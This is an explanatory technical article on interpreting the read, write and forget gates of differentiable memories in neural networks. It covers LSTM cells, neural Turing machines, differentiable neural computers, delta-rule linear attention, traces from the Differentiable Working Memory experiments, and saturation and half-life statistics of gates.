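# Interpreting the learned read, write and forget operations of differentiable memory

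## What a differentiable memory is and which of its controls can be inspected

A differentiable memory is a store inside a neural network whose reading, writing and erasing are continuous operations, so that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can train them. Gradient descent computes how the network's error would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, then moves every number in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers design the mechanisms for storing and deleting, but training determines what is stored and deleted. The result of training is a large set of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

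Interpreting those numbers means finding out what a trained network keeps, what it discards, and why. The designs range from the long short-term memory (LSTM) of 1997 to layers inside some of the largest language models of 2026. They look quite different, but they all share a handful of operations.

### Why a network needs a memory, and why a blurry one

A network that reads a text word by word has to carry information forward from each word to the next. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) gives this example: John is in the playground. John picks up the football. Where is the football? The answer depends on both of the first two sentences, which the network has already read when it reaches the question.

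A plain recurrent network retains information about earlier inputs by feeding its own previous activity back in alongside each new input. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains why this works badly over long gaps. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a connection weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. The slope of the usual S-shaped function never exceeds 0.25, so with weights below 4.0 the signal tends to shrink exponentially and the network learns almost nothing about distant inputs. The paper also describes a conflict over writing, in which the same incoming connection has to let one input in for storage and keep later ones out, so training pushes its weight in opposite directions.

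A conventional computer would write the two facts to two addresses and fetch them later. But an address is a whole number, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. If a network emitted the address 7, a tiny change to its parameters would nearly always leave the address and the error unchanged, and in the rare remaining case the address would jump to 8. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) solves this with "blurry" reads and writes, which act on every memory cell to a greater or lesser degree. Shifting the emphasis on a cell from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the output a little, and training can measure whether the change helped. Blurriness also makes the memory harder to interpret, because stored items are rarely in exactly one place and rarely completely erased.

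### The LSTM cell

An LSTM stores information in cells that each hold a single number. Gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1, scale what enters, what stays and what leaves:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cells at step $t$, $z_t$ is the candidate new content, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The input gate $i_t$ scales the new content, the forget gate $f_t$ scales the old, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what the rest of the network receives. The network computes each gate as a weighted sum of the current input and its own previous output, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. The standard version described in *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) also feeds the cell's own content into its gates.

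The name "forget gate" is misleading. The gate's value multiplies the old content, so a value near 1 keeps the content and a value near 0 deletes it. "Retention factor" is a safer term. Small departures from 1 compound over repeated steps. A retention factor of 0.99 at every step halves the old content in 69 steps, and a factor of 0.9 halves it in about seven.

The 1997 design had no forget gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed the cell's connection to itself at 1.0 so that error signals could pass backwards through it undiminished, and they reported bridging gaps of more than 1,000 steps. They introduced the input gate to protect stored content from irrelevant inputs, but whether a trained gate responds to relevance is an empirical question. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate in *Learning to Forget* (2000), after finding that a cell's content could grow until the network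 broke down when the input was a continuous stream with no marked ends.

Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect, over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the forget gate and the function applied to the cell's output were the most critical components. This is good evidence that these networks need to delete things, but it doesn't show what prompts a deletion.

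### The neural Turing machine

An LSTM has no addresses: every cell has its own fixed gates. The neural Turing machine separates the store from the controller, the part of the network that emits the signals which operate the memory. The store is a matrix $M$ with one row per memory cell, so that a cell now holds a whole vector. To read, the controller produces a read weighting $w_t$, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the memory returns the weighted average of its rows:

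$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

Writing takes an erase vector $e_t$, an add vector $a_t$ and a write weighting, which has the same form as a read weighting. The erase comes first and the addition second:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot \left[\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\, e_t\right] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

Suppose a cell holds [1, 1], its write weighting is 0.9, the erase vector is [1, 1] and the add vector is [0, 1]. Erasing multiplies each number by 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves [0.1, 0.1]. Adding 0.9 × [0, 1] then gives [0.1, 1.0].

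So a tenth of the old content survives a write that was meant to replace it. The remnant is visible in the first position but hidden in the second, where the 1.0 consists of 0.9 new content and 0.1 old. If the cell had started at [1, 0], the same write would have left 0.9 in the second position. The write also changes other cells. Because the weights sum to 1, the remaining 0.1 falls on them, and if it all fell on one cell that also held [1, 1], that cell now holds [0.9, 1.0]. In the original machine, slightly more old content would survive, because its erase values lie strictly between 0 and 1 and can only approach a vector of ones.

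The weightings come from content-based and location-based addressing. In content-based addressing, the controller emits a key, a vector that the machine compares with every cell, and the best-matching cells receive most of the weight. The controller also emits a number called the key strength, which sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the best match. In location-based addressing, the machine shifts the previous step's weighting along the cells, which suits stepping through a list. Shifting can also blur the weighting. If a shift leaves 0.8 of the weight in place and moves 0.1 to each side, a weighting focused on one cell spreads over three, and the controller has to emit another number to sharpen it.

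### The differentiable neural computer

Two years later, the same group at Google DeepMind published a successor, the differentiable neural computer. It keeps the weighted read and the erase-then-add write but changes how the controller selects memory cells. The neural Turing machine had no way to release a cell for reuse, keep blocks of data from overlapping, or recover the order of writes after the write head jumped elsewhere.

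The new machine keeps a usage counter between 0 and 1 for every location. An allocation weighting $a_t$ points to the least-used locations, a content weighting $c_t$ points to locations that match a key, and the write weighting mixes them:

$$w_t = g^{w}_t\left[\,g^{a}_t\, a_t + (1-g^{a}_t)\, c_t\right]$$

The allocation gate $g^a_t$ sets the mixture. The write gate $g^w_t$ scales the whole, and at 0 the machine writes nothing, whatever the other signals are. Usage then changes according to

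$$u_t = \left(u_{t-1} + w_{t-1} - u_{t-1}\odot w_{t-1}\right)\odot \psi_t$$

so that writing raises it and only the factor $\psi_t$ can lower it. That factor depends on the free gates, one for each read head. With a single head, $\psi_t(i)$ is 1 minus the free gate times the read weighting that location $i$ has just received. A fully used location that the head has read with weighting 0.9, with the free gate at 1, drops to a usage of 0.1. The convention is thus the reverse of the LSTM's: a free gate near 1 releases and a forget gate near 1 keeps. Freeing also touches only the counter. The old content stays in the location until some later write erases it, which is one of the faults that other researchers afterwards diagnosed and repaired.

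The machine records the order of its writes in a temporal link matrix. The entry for locations $i$ and $j$ is close to 1 if $i$ was the next location written after $j$. Each read head has a read mode, three numbers that set how much it looks up locations by key, moves forwards along the links and moves backwards along them.

Graves and colleagues compared the differentiable neural computer with an LSTM on following a path through a randomly generated graph, given as a shuffled list of connections. The best LSTM from an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first level of the training curriculum after almost two million examples, while differentiable neural computers averaged 98.8% on the last level after about one million. These 2016 results come from small synthetic problems with at most 512 memory locations, and large language models did not generally adopt the design. Its controls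 are still the easiest to read of any memory described here, with a separate signal for nearly every operation.

### Linear attention and the delta rule

Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, solve the storage problem by brute force. For every past token (a word or piece of a word) they keep a key and a value, and each new token emits a query that they compare with all the keys. Nothing needs deleting, but the store grows with the text. Linear attention keeps one matrix of fixed size instead, the recurrent state $S_t$, and adds every key-value pair into it:

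$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The read $o_t$ is the state multiplied by the query $q_t$. Because the state only accumulates, the read includes contributions from every stored key that resembles the query. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference the central failure that newer variants try to fix.

The fixes are decay and correction. Decay multiplies the whole state by a retention factor $\alpha_t$ before each write. Correction is the delta rule: the layer first reads what the memory now returns for the new key, and writes only the difference between that and the new value, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$. Gated DeltaNet, a layer now in wide use, does both, and Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write it as

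$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

In the delta rule with keys of length 1, a write strength of 1 replaces whatever the memory returned for that key with the new value, and a write strength of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the same key arrives first with the value 3 and then with 5, and there is no decay, plain linear attention returns 8. The delta rule returns 5 at full strength, or 4 if the second write has strength 0.5.

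When two keys are similar but not identical, writing to one also changes the value returned for the other. If their dot product is 0.5, then after both writes the delta rule returns exactly 5 for the newer key, but 4.75 instead of the original 3 for the older one. The older item was never deleted, and no gate value at either step shows that it was altered.

Recent variants give the network finer controls. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) introduces Kimi Delta Attention, which assigns each channel of the key its own retention factor. Hatamizadeh and colleagues then split the write strength in two, because in the equation above a single number sets both how much old content to remove and how much new content to insert. A high $\beta_t$ in Gated DeltaNet might therefore reflect a stale entry that had to be removed or a new one worth keeping, and an interpreter cannot tell which from the number alone.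 *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Mamba-2, another widely used layer, the input and forget gates come from one signal, so a strong write always brings strong decay.

Replacement is also not always what a task calls for. Hartl and colleagues trained several memories on a majority-counting task at length 128 and tested them at length 2,048. Gated DeltaNet, which overwrites when a key repeats, fell to 0.268 accuracy, while a matrix-memory descendant of the LSTM that simply adds kept 0.763. (Hochreiter is among the authors, and the comparison favours his own line of designs, but the counting result is what the equations would lead one to expect.)

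Such layers are now used in very large production models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention, with a context of a million tokens according to the company's announcement. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, and the version reviewed in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* has 397 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering account of training on that model, reports that removing the Gated DeltaNet layers multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. This suggests that the model relies on these memories, although the comparison is uneven because there are three times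 as many Gated DeltaNet layers to remove, and deleting a layer removes more than its memory.

### Retaining, ignoring, overwriting and forgetting

A good deal of confusion in this field comes from using "forgetting" for four different events, but the equations allow stricter definitions. Retaining an item means carrying its stored content into the next step nearly unchanged. Ignoring an item means never writing it. Overwriting replaces old content with new content. Forgetting removes old content, by gradual decay or outright erasure, without replacing it.

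| Operation | LSTM cell | Neural Turing machine, cell $i$ | Differentiable neural computer, location $i$ | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | $f$ near 1 | $w(i)\,e$ near 0 | Write weighting near 0 at $i$, usage still high | $\alpha$ near 1, with $\beta$ near 0 or a new key unlike the stored one |
| Ignore | $i$ near 0 | Add vector near 0 | Write gate near 0 | $\beta$ near 0 |
| Overwrite | $f$ near 0, $i$ near 1 | $w(i)$ and $e$ near 1, add vector holds the new content | As in the neural Turing machine, with the write gate near 1 | $\beta$ near 1 with the same key |
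| Forget | $f$ below 1, $i$ near 0 | $w(i)\,e$ above 0, add vector near 0 | Erasure with a write vector near 0, or a free gate near 1 followed by reuse | $\alpha$ below 1 |

Some combinations don't match any single row of the table. An LSTM cell with its input and forget gates both at 1 adds the new number to the old one and stores only the sum. A neural Turing machine has no write gate, and its write weights must sum to 1, so it can ignore an input and leave its memory nearly unchanged only by emitting erase and add vectors that are both close to zero.

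An observer needs the gate values from every step to tell whether an item missing from the final memory was never written or was written and then forgotten. Retention also doesn't prove that the model uses an item, since an LSTM can hold a number for a thousand steps while its output gate stays closed.

### Relevance and its rivals

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted gates that shut out irrelevant inputs. A memory's control is relevance-driven when it keeps or discards an item because of how useful that item is for the task. Several simpler rules can produce the same behaviour on most examples.

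In the football example, a network that answers "playground" has evidently kept John's location. It may have done so because the sentence was recent, since a retention factor below 1 at every step favours recent items whatever they contain. It may keep all place names, which is a rule about item type, or whatever opens a story, which is a rule about position. Or it may keep what it had not already stored, which is a rule about novelty. The delta rule is biased towards novelty before any learning, because it writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. Newer designs go further and scale their updates by surprise.

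The rule about type is hard to distinguish from a judgement of relevance. If the training questions always ask for places, keeping place names is useful, so gradient descent will find that rule. The network has then learned a fact about places in general, and does not assess whether this place matters to this question. An experiment can separate the two only if the same sentence matters in one run and not in another, with its wording, age, position and novelty held constant. An experimenter could announce before the story begins that the question will concern John, or that it will concern Mary, and then compare the gates at the sentence about John.

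A network can tailor what it writes to a question only if the question is announced first. In the football example the question follows the story, so when the network writes, it can rely only on how often similar sentences proved useful in training. Any selection specific to the question must happen at the read. The block-puzzle experiments of Graves and colleagues had the same structure. The network received several goals and only afterwards a cue naming the one to carry out, so the right policy was to store every goal and use the read heads to select among them. Storing everything under those conditions is therefore not evidence against relevance-driven control.

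### What an observer can record

A program can save every value in the equations while the network runs. For an LSTM, these values are the three gates and the content of every cell at every step. A neural Turing machine adds keys, erase and add vectors, the full matrix of contents, what each head reads, and the weightings. Of all the values in these designs, the weightings are the closest to a direct record of where the network stored an item and where it looked for it.

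The differentiable neural computer has even more values to inspect. With $R$ read heads and memory locations of width $W$, its controller emits $WR + 3W + 5R + 3$ memory signals per step. With two heads and a width of 10, that is 63 numbers, not counting the usage vector, the link matrix and the memory contents.

In linear attention, an observer can inspect the retention factors, write strengths, keys, values, queries, the state and the read. There is no read weighting to inspect, because the state merges past tokens into one matrix. The observer has to reconstruct an earlier token's effective weight, which is how much it contributes to a later read. With decay alone, this weight is the product of all the retention factors since the write, times the match between query and key. For example, a token written 20 steps ago under a steady retention factor of 0.95, with a match of 0.5, has an effective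 weight of about 0.18. The delta rule complicates the calculation, because every later write with a similar key also subtracts some of what was stored.

Reading these numbers from a current model depends partly on tooling. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording the internal activity of language models, now includes an adapter for Qwen3.5 that covers both its linear and full-attention layers, according to the documentation of its *qwen3_5 module*. In a hybrid model like this, a fact that has decayed out of every recurrent state may still reach the output through the full-attention layers, which keep their own keys and values for every token. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear attention builds the query and full attention performs the look-up.

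## Traces of single runs on tasks where the right strategy is known

The most direct way to interpret a differentiable memory is to watch it solve a small artificial task with known solutions. The experimenter first works out which sequences of reads and writes would solve the task, then trains a network on it. Plotting the trained network's weightings, gates and contents for one example, with time along one axis and memory cells along the other, gives a trace. The trace shows two diagonal lines, one for the writes and one for the reads, if the network stores a list in neighbouring cells and plays it back, and a sawtooth if it keeps reusing the same few cells.

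### Copying lists and reusing cells

Graves and colleagues used traces in 2014 to find out how the neural Turing machine copies a list. They trained it on lists of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. A flag marked the end of each list, after which the machine had to reproduce the list with no further input. In the trace, each write fell almost entirely on one cell, and the next fell on the cell beside it. After the flag, the read weighting jumped back to the first of these cells and moved through them in the same order, and the vectors the machine read matched those it had added. Graves and colleagues summarised the behaviour as a short program: write, step forward, repeat until the flag, go back to the start, then read and step forward.

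That program also helps explain a mistake the machine made on a list of 120 vectors, when it output one vector twice and every later vector one step late. A head that failed to advance once would cause exactly this error, whereas fading memory contents would have damaged scattered bits.

Traces can also correct an observer's idea of what is worth storing. In a second task, the machine received several items separated by delimiters, then one of the items again, and had to output the item that had followed it. The trace showed a write at every delimiter, with a different vector each time. Graves and colleagues concluded that the machine was storing a compressed summary of the item it had just received. When an item was repeated, the machine computed the same summary, found the matching cell by content and started reading from the next cell. An observer who had assumed the delimiters were irrelevant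 would have counted these writes as a fault.

In 2016 Graves and colleagues published a trace of the differentiable neural computer's gates. The network received ten random lists, 50 vectors in total, and had to reproduce each list right after receiving it. It had only ten memory locations and reused them repeatedly, with the free gate active during reads and the allocation gate active during writes.

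So the network does reuse its memory, and the gates work as their designers intended. It is less clear why the network releases memory when it does. The network never needs a list again after reproducing it, so a rule of releasing whatever it has just read would produce the same trace as a rule of releasing whatever is no longer useful. A task in which the network had to reproduce some lists twice would distinguish the two rules.

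### The Differentiable Working Memory

Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Learning to Remember, Forget, and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory* that their model's behaviour is interpretable and that the model learns to "retain, ignore or forget information based on its relevance". The group, at IBM's Almaden laboratory, modelled its Differentiable Working Memory on human working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind while using them. Psychologists put the human capacity at about three to five items and often measure it with tasks that mix items to remember with distractions.

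Like the neural Turing machine, the model stores vectors in a matrix of cells and writes to them by erasing and then adding. Reads and writes share a single attention $w_t$, so one plot shows where the network reads and where it writes. The way this attention moves is new. At each step it can stay where it is or jump to a bookmark, and then shift by at most one cell in either direction. The cells form a ring, so a shift past the last cell leads to the first. The published equations include no look-up by content.

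A bookmark is a saved copy of an earlier attention. Two were enough for every task. The static bookmark always points to the starting position, and the dynamic bookmark $B_t$ changes according to

$$B_t = g_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-g_t)\,B_{t-1}$$

A bookmark gate $g_t$ of 1 saves the current attention, and a gate of 0 leaves the bookmark alone. (Bouhadjar and Jayram (2018), in *Source code for miprometheus.models.dwm.interface*, use the opposite convention in the released program, where 1 keeps the old bookmark. Anyone who plots gates from that program and interprets them with the paper's formula will get every bookmark backwards.)

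Three jump gates, which sum to 1, then blend the current attention with the two bookmarks:

$$\tilde{w}_t = \delta^{0}_t\,w_{t-1} + \delta^{1}_t\,B_{t-1} + \delta^{2}_t\,B^{\text{start}}$$

Finally, the network shifts the blend along the ring and sharpens it. Suppose the attention is on cell 5, and the jump gates give 0.1 to staying there and 0.9 to the static bookmark at cell 0. After a shift of one cell forwards, cell 1 has a weight of 0.9 and cell 6 has 0.1. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 makes these weights about 0.999 and 0.001, so nearly all the weight ends up on one cell even when the jump is imprecise.

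Within a step, the network reads the attended cell, runs the controller, edits that cell and then moves the attention. In a trace, a new item therefore appears in the cell where the attention was at the end of the previous step.

The controller is a plain recurrent network with five hidden units. Each input item has eight data bits and two to four control bits, and Jayram and colleagues made the controller smaller than one item so that it could not serve as a second memory. A common difficulty with traces is that a large recurrent controller can hold items internally, where a plot of the external memory would not show them. Five units leave little room for that, although they can hold a flag or two.

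### Eight tasks and what the scores measure

The tasks adapt psychological tests to streams of random eight-bit items. Each stream consists of subsequences, and each subsequence starts with a command marker, a special item that indicates its type. The network must learn from its errors what each marker means. In the table, $x$ and $y$ are two types of subsequence. The percentages are accuracies at a test length of 1,000, and the last column gives the number of training runs, out of ten, in which the Differentiable Working Memory (DWM) reached the target loss on validation data. DNC is the differentiable neural computer.

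| Task | Required output | LSTM | DNC | DWM | DWM runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Recall | All items in order | 50.20 | 64.64 | 100 | 10 |
| Reverse Recall | All items in reverse order | 50.38 | 50.15 | 99.76 | 7 |
| Rotate Shape | Each item with its bits rotated by half its length | 50.20 | 60.91 | 100 | 10 |
| Reading Span | The last item of each subsequence | 50.44 | 49.04 | 91.88 | 8 |
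| Forget | Each $y$ immediately, then every $x$ at the end | 50.45 | 49.94 | 94.11 | 5 |
| Operation Span | Each $y$ rotated immediately, then every $x$ at the end | 51.26 | 53.61 | 99.64 | 3 |
| Scratch Pad | Only the last subsequence | 70.02 | 74.97 | 100 | 9 |
| Ignore | Every $x$ and no $y$ | 50.89 | 49.99 | 90.05 | 8 |

The models trained on much shorter inputs of up to ten items in the first three tasks, and up to three subsequences of at most six items in the others. For those other tasks, a test length of 1,000 means 50 subsequences of 20 items. All the models scored 100% at the training lengths, so the differences in the table show how well they generalise to longer inputs. The new model has 1,066 trainable parameters, compared with 4,792 for the DNC and about 5.3 million for the LSTM.

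The paper does not define the percentage it reports. In the scoring code, McAvoy (2018) computes it as accuracy per output bit, counting only the positions where the task requires an answer. Guessing therefore scores about 50%, and the LSTM and the DNC finished at about that level on Ignore and Forget.

The same definition makes 90.05% on Ignore less impressive than it looks. If bit errors were independent, only about 43% of the eight-bit items would be entirely correct (0.9005 to the eighth power). If the network instead lost some items completely and guessed their bits, about 80% would be correct. The paper reports neither the share of entirely correct items nor the spread between runs.

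The comparison favours the older models in one respect. Where those models failed to converge, Jayram and colleagues reported the single best model, but for the new model they reported an average over runs. However, they did not test a neural Turing machine, which also moves its attention by circular shifts and in 2014 had already copied lists several times longer than its training lists. Without that test, we can't tell from the scores how much of the generalisation comes from the bookmarks.

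High scores on Ignore and Forget imply that the $x$ items occupy adjacent cells, with no $y$ items left between them. At the end of either task, the network has to output every $x$ item in order, one per step. Under the model's equations, its attention moves by at most one cell per step, apart from jumps to two bookmarks, so it has no practical way to skip dozens of stored distractors. A DNC could leave the distractors in place and jump past them by key, but the design of the attention in the Differentiable Working Memory prevents this, whether or not memory is scarce.

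### Overwriting on Scratch Pad

In the Scratch Pad task, the network must recall only the last subsequence. Jayram and colleagues listed two strategies for this. Under "Expand", the network writes each subsequence after the previous one and moves the dynamic bookmark to the start of the newest. At the recall marker, it jumps to that bookmark and reads forwards. Under "Overwrite", the network jumps back to the static bookmark at every marker, so each new subsequence replaces the one before it.

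The network had enough cells to store the entire input, and the experimenters expected it might use them. To their surprise, it always learned Overwrite, at every memory size that could hold one subsequence. The published trace, from training episode 969 (an episode is one batch of sequences), shows the network writing the items of five successive subsequences to addresses 3 to 7 and leaving addresses 1 and 2 unchanged.

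A trace of this kind can rule out a strategy without any interpretation of the stored vectors. In an erase-then-add memory, a cell with zero attention cannot change. If the attention stays within a few cells while five subsequences arrive, the network has not stored them end to end in the matrix. This argument requires sharp attention, because even a small weight on a distant cell would leave some information about an item there.

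Jayram and colleagues explained the overwriting mainly by how easy it is to learn, rather than by the irrelevance of the old subsequences. The network can jump to the static bookmark both at the marker that opens a subsequence and at the marker that requests recall, and shift by one cell on every other input. It never has to use the dynamic bookmark. It loses the old subsequences because it keeps returning to the start, and training never corrects this because losing them does no harm. Discarding them also brought no benefit, since the memory had cells to spare.

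Late in training, the dynamic bookmark in these runs typically followed the current attention from cell to cell, but the network never jumped to it. An observer could easily have mistaken this movement for careful record-keeping. A control signal can vary in a regular and meaningful-looking way without affecting the output, so an interpreter has to check the gate that determines whether the signal is used.

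### Overwriting or skipping on Ignore

In the Ignore task, the network has to recall the $x$ subsequences and leave out the distractor $y$ subsequences. Jayram and colleagues again described two strategies, and this time training produced both.

Under "Overwrite", the network stores distractors in consecutive cells, like everything else, but keeps the dynamic bookmark on the first distractor's cell. When the next $x$ marker arrives, attention jumps back to the bookmark and the new $x$ items replace the distractors. Under "Skip", attention moves forward for each $x$ item but stays on one cell throughout each $y$ subsequence.

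Either strategy can produce perfect output, so a network's strategy has to be identified from its trace rather than its accuracy. In one network the attention moves forward and then jumps back, and in another it stays flat wherever the distractors arrive. Bouhadjar's (2018) master's thesis, *Differentiable Working Memory*, labels the Overwrite example "sufficient memory" and the Skip example "insufficient memory". A shortage of memory may therefore have encouraged skipping, but two runs are too few to establish that, and neither text reports how often each strategy appeared at each memory size.

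One training run shifted from the first strategy towards the second. The experimenters gave the network the same input sequence at two points in training. At episode 1,757, the attention moved forward for both $x$ and $y$ items, while the dynamic bookmark followed it during $x$ and froze during $y$. By episode 17,685, the attention itself froze during $y$. Further training can thus change the mechanism while the task stays the same, so an interpretation of a network applies to a particular stage of its training.

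Jayram and colleagues argued that Skip takes longer to learn because the network has to remember which mode it is in. Overwrite needs a special response only when a marker appears. Skip needs one response for every $x$ item and another for every $y$ item, long after the marker has gone, so they concluded that the controller must carry the mode in its hidden state. But in their own early trace, at episode 1,757, the bookmark was already behaving differently during $x$ and $y$, so the information about the mode was already available somewhere. The network still lacked a connection from that information to the shift. This reading fits the paper's remark that a bookmark has a simpler gating mechanism than the attention.

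The network could also store the mode in memory instead of in the hidden state. The controller receives the vector just read from the attended cell, so it could write a flag into that cell when the $y$ marker arrives and read the flag back at every following step, as long as the attention doesn't move. Graves and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a controller with no internal memory can imitate a recurrent one by reading and writing at the same location on every step. A network that keeps its attention on one cell during the distractors could do this.

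This possibility affects what "Skip" means. The name suggests that the network never writes the distractors, but the evidence described in the paper is that the attention stays on one cell. In the program by Bouhadjar and Jayram, every step erases from the attended cell and adds to it, and there is no write gate to prevent this. Suppose three distractors arrive while one cell has the full attention. If the erase vector is all ones and the add vector is a copy of the item, the network overwrites the cell with each distractor in turn, and then with the next $x$ item. If both vectors are close to zero, the cell barely changes, and the network is ignoring the distractors. The path of the attention and the final answer are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

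A plot of the erase and add vectors during the distractors would show whether the network changes the memory at that stage. Testing a smaller memory could also help. If the ring had no spare cell, the attention would stay on a cell whose content was still needed, and the network could recall everything correctly only if it wrote nothing there or rewrote the same content.

### When the items do not fit

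Bouhadjar also tested the network with a memory too small to hold every item. He used Serial Recall with ten items and reduced the memory from 13 cells down to 3. With eight cells, accuracy was 90%, and the trace showed the network writing the last two items to the cells that already held the first two. It recalled the six middle items well and the other four with some errors. Bouhadjar suggested that the overwritten items partly survived because the network was exploiting similarities among those four.

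A network could get the same score without any such skill. If the last two of the ten items completely replace the first two, the network outputs eight items correctly and the wrong item in the other two positions. Two random items agree on half their bits on average, so it still gets 50% in those positions, for a total of (8 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 10 = 90%. A mixture of the old and new items in each shared cell would give the same average, with the errors spread over four items instead of two. The score is therefore no evidence of compression. Showing whether the first two items survived would require separate scores for each position, compared with what chance agreement predicts.

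Every item in Serial Recall matters equally, but the losses in this trace depended on position, falling on the four items that shared cells after the attention had gone round the ring. Bouhadjar expected human working memory to keep the last eight items instead, and he regarded this difference as a fault in the design.

### "Based on its relevance"

Jayram and colleagues have a reasonable case for their claim. The network learned from its errors which marker introduced items it would need later and which introduced the useless $y$ items, and it kept applying the distinction to inputs far longer than any in training. Psychologists use similar markers in tests of human working memory and still describe the results in terms of relevance. The Ignore traces support the claim if "based on relevance" means only that training tied the storage of an item to a cue that predicts its usefulness.

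A simpler rule fits these traces as well as relevance-driven control does, so they do not establish that the network judges relevance. In every Ignore example the $x$ items matter and the $y$ items do not. The rule "advance after an $x$ marker and stay put after a $y$ marker" depends only on item type, yet it accounts for the whole trace. An opening cue telling the network which type it will have to recall could distinguish this rule from a judgement of relevance, as with John and Mary in the football story.

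Reading Span, already in the battery, comes a little closer to a test. The network must recall the last item of each subsequence, but it can't know that an item is the last until the next marker arrives. A sensible strategy is to overwrite each item with the next and move to a new memory location only at a marker. The paper's traces cover only Scratch Pad and Ignore, so they don't show whether the network does this, or what it does on the Forget task, where only half of the training runs converged. The evidence for "forget" is a score, the constraint on where the items can lie, and the overwriting on Scratch Pad, which the experimenters attributed to ease of learning.

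The claim rests on few networks. Jayram and colleagues trained ten networks for each task and analysed several on Scratch Pad, but they published only one trace for that task, traces from two runs on Ignore, and the pair showing the change of strategy. These traces are good evidence that each strategy can arise, but they don't show how common each one is.

All of these traces come from a network running undisturbed. The experimenters never held the attention still during an $x$ subsequence or forced it forward during a $y$ one, as later studies of other memories did with their gates. This hardly matters for Scratch Pad, because its equations make it impossible to change an unattended cell. It matters a great deal for the controller, because the traces show the attention stopping when distractors arrive but don't show whether the signal that stops it comes from the hidden state, a flag in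 the attended cell, or both.

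## Statistics of gate values across a trained network

A trace records only one run. To describe a whole network, researchers usually run it over a large test set, record every gate at every step, and summarize each gate in one or two numbers. The usual ones are saturation, how often a gate is near its limits, and half-life, how long stored content takes to decay by half.

### Saturation and half-life

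In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) called a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9. They measured the fraction of time each gate spends left-saturated and the fraction it spends right-saturated. In a saturation plot, each gate is a point, with the right-saturated fraction on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated fraction on the vertical. An LSTM forget gate in the bottom right corner is almost always open, so its cell keeps its content. A forget gate in the top left corner deletes its cell's content at almost every step. A gate near the origin spends most of its time at intermediate values.

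Half-life applies to retention factors. Because decay multiplies from step to step, the right average is an average of logarithms:

$$\tau_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the retention factor at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. For a constant factor the formula gives:

| Retention factor | Half-life in steps | Share left after 100 steps |
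|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

Classifying gates by the saturation threshold obscures most of this range. Forget gates fixed at 0.91 and 0.999 are both right-saturated at every step, although the second has a half-life about a hundred times that of the first.

Half-life can also mislead because it averages over time. Suppose a gate stays at 0.999 for 99 steps, drops to 0.001 on the hundredth and then repeats the cycle. The formula gives a half-life of ten steps. But an item written just after a drop still has 91% of its strength 99 steps later, then almost disappears in a single step, so nothing in this memory fades over ten steps. The saturation figures (99% right, 1% left) would reveal this pattern, so it is useful to report them alongside the half-life.

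In a memory that uses the delta rule, the half-life also does not account for overwriting. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds half-lives from under one token to over a billion in models trained to copy text, but notes that the formula measures decay independently of the delta update. A single write can still replace an item whose half-life is a billion tokens.

### Early results from LSTMs and GRUs

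Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. In a three-layer LSTM, several forget gates were right-saturated (near 1) almost all the time. None was left-saturated (near 0) almost all the time, so no cell worked purely from the current input. No output gate was consistently open or shut. Gates in the first layer mostly stayed at intermediate values. This pattern appeared in all the models, and they could not explain it.

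"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes the cells with open forget gates as holding their values "for very long time periods". The saturation figures alone show only that the half-life is more than about seven characters. The contents of individual cells gave stronger evidence. One cell stayed on inside a quotation for about 230 characters, even though training sent error signals back over only 100. To hold a value that long and lose no more than half of it, a cell needs an average retention factor of about 0.997. The quotation cell may have retained its value this well, or the network may have rewritten the value at every step. Another cell started high at each new line and fell slowly until the next, and others switched on inside comments or rose with the indentation of the code.

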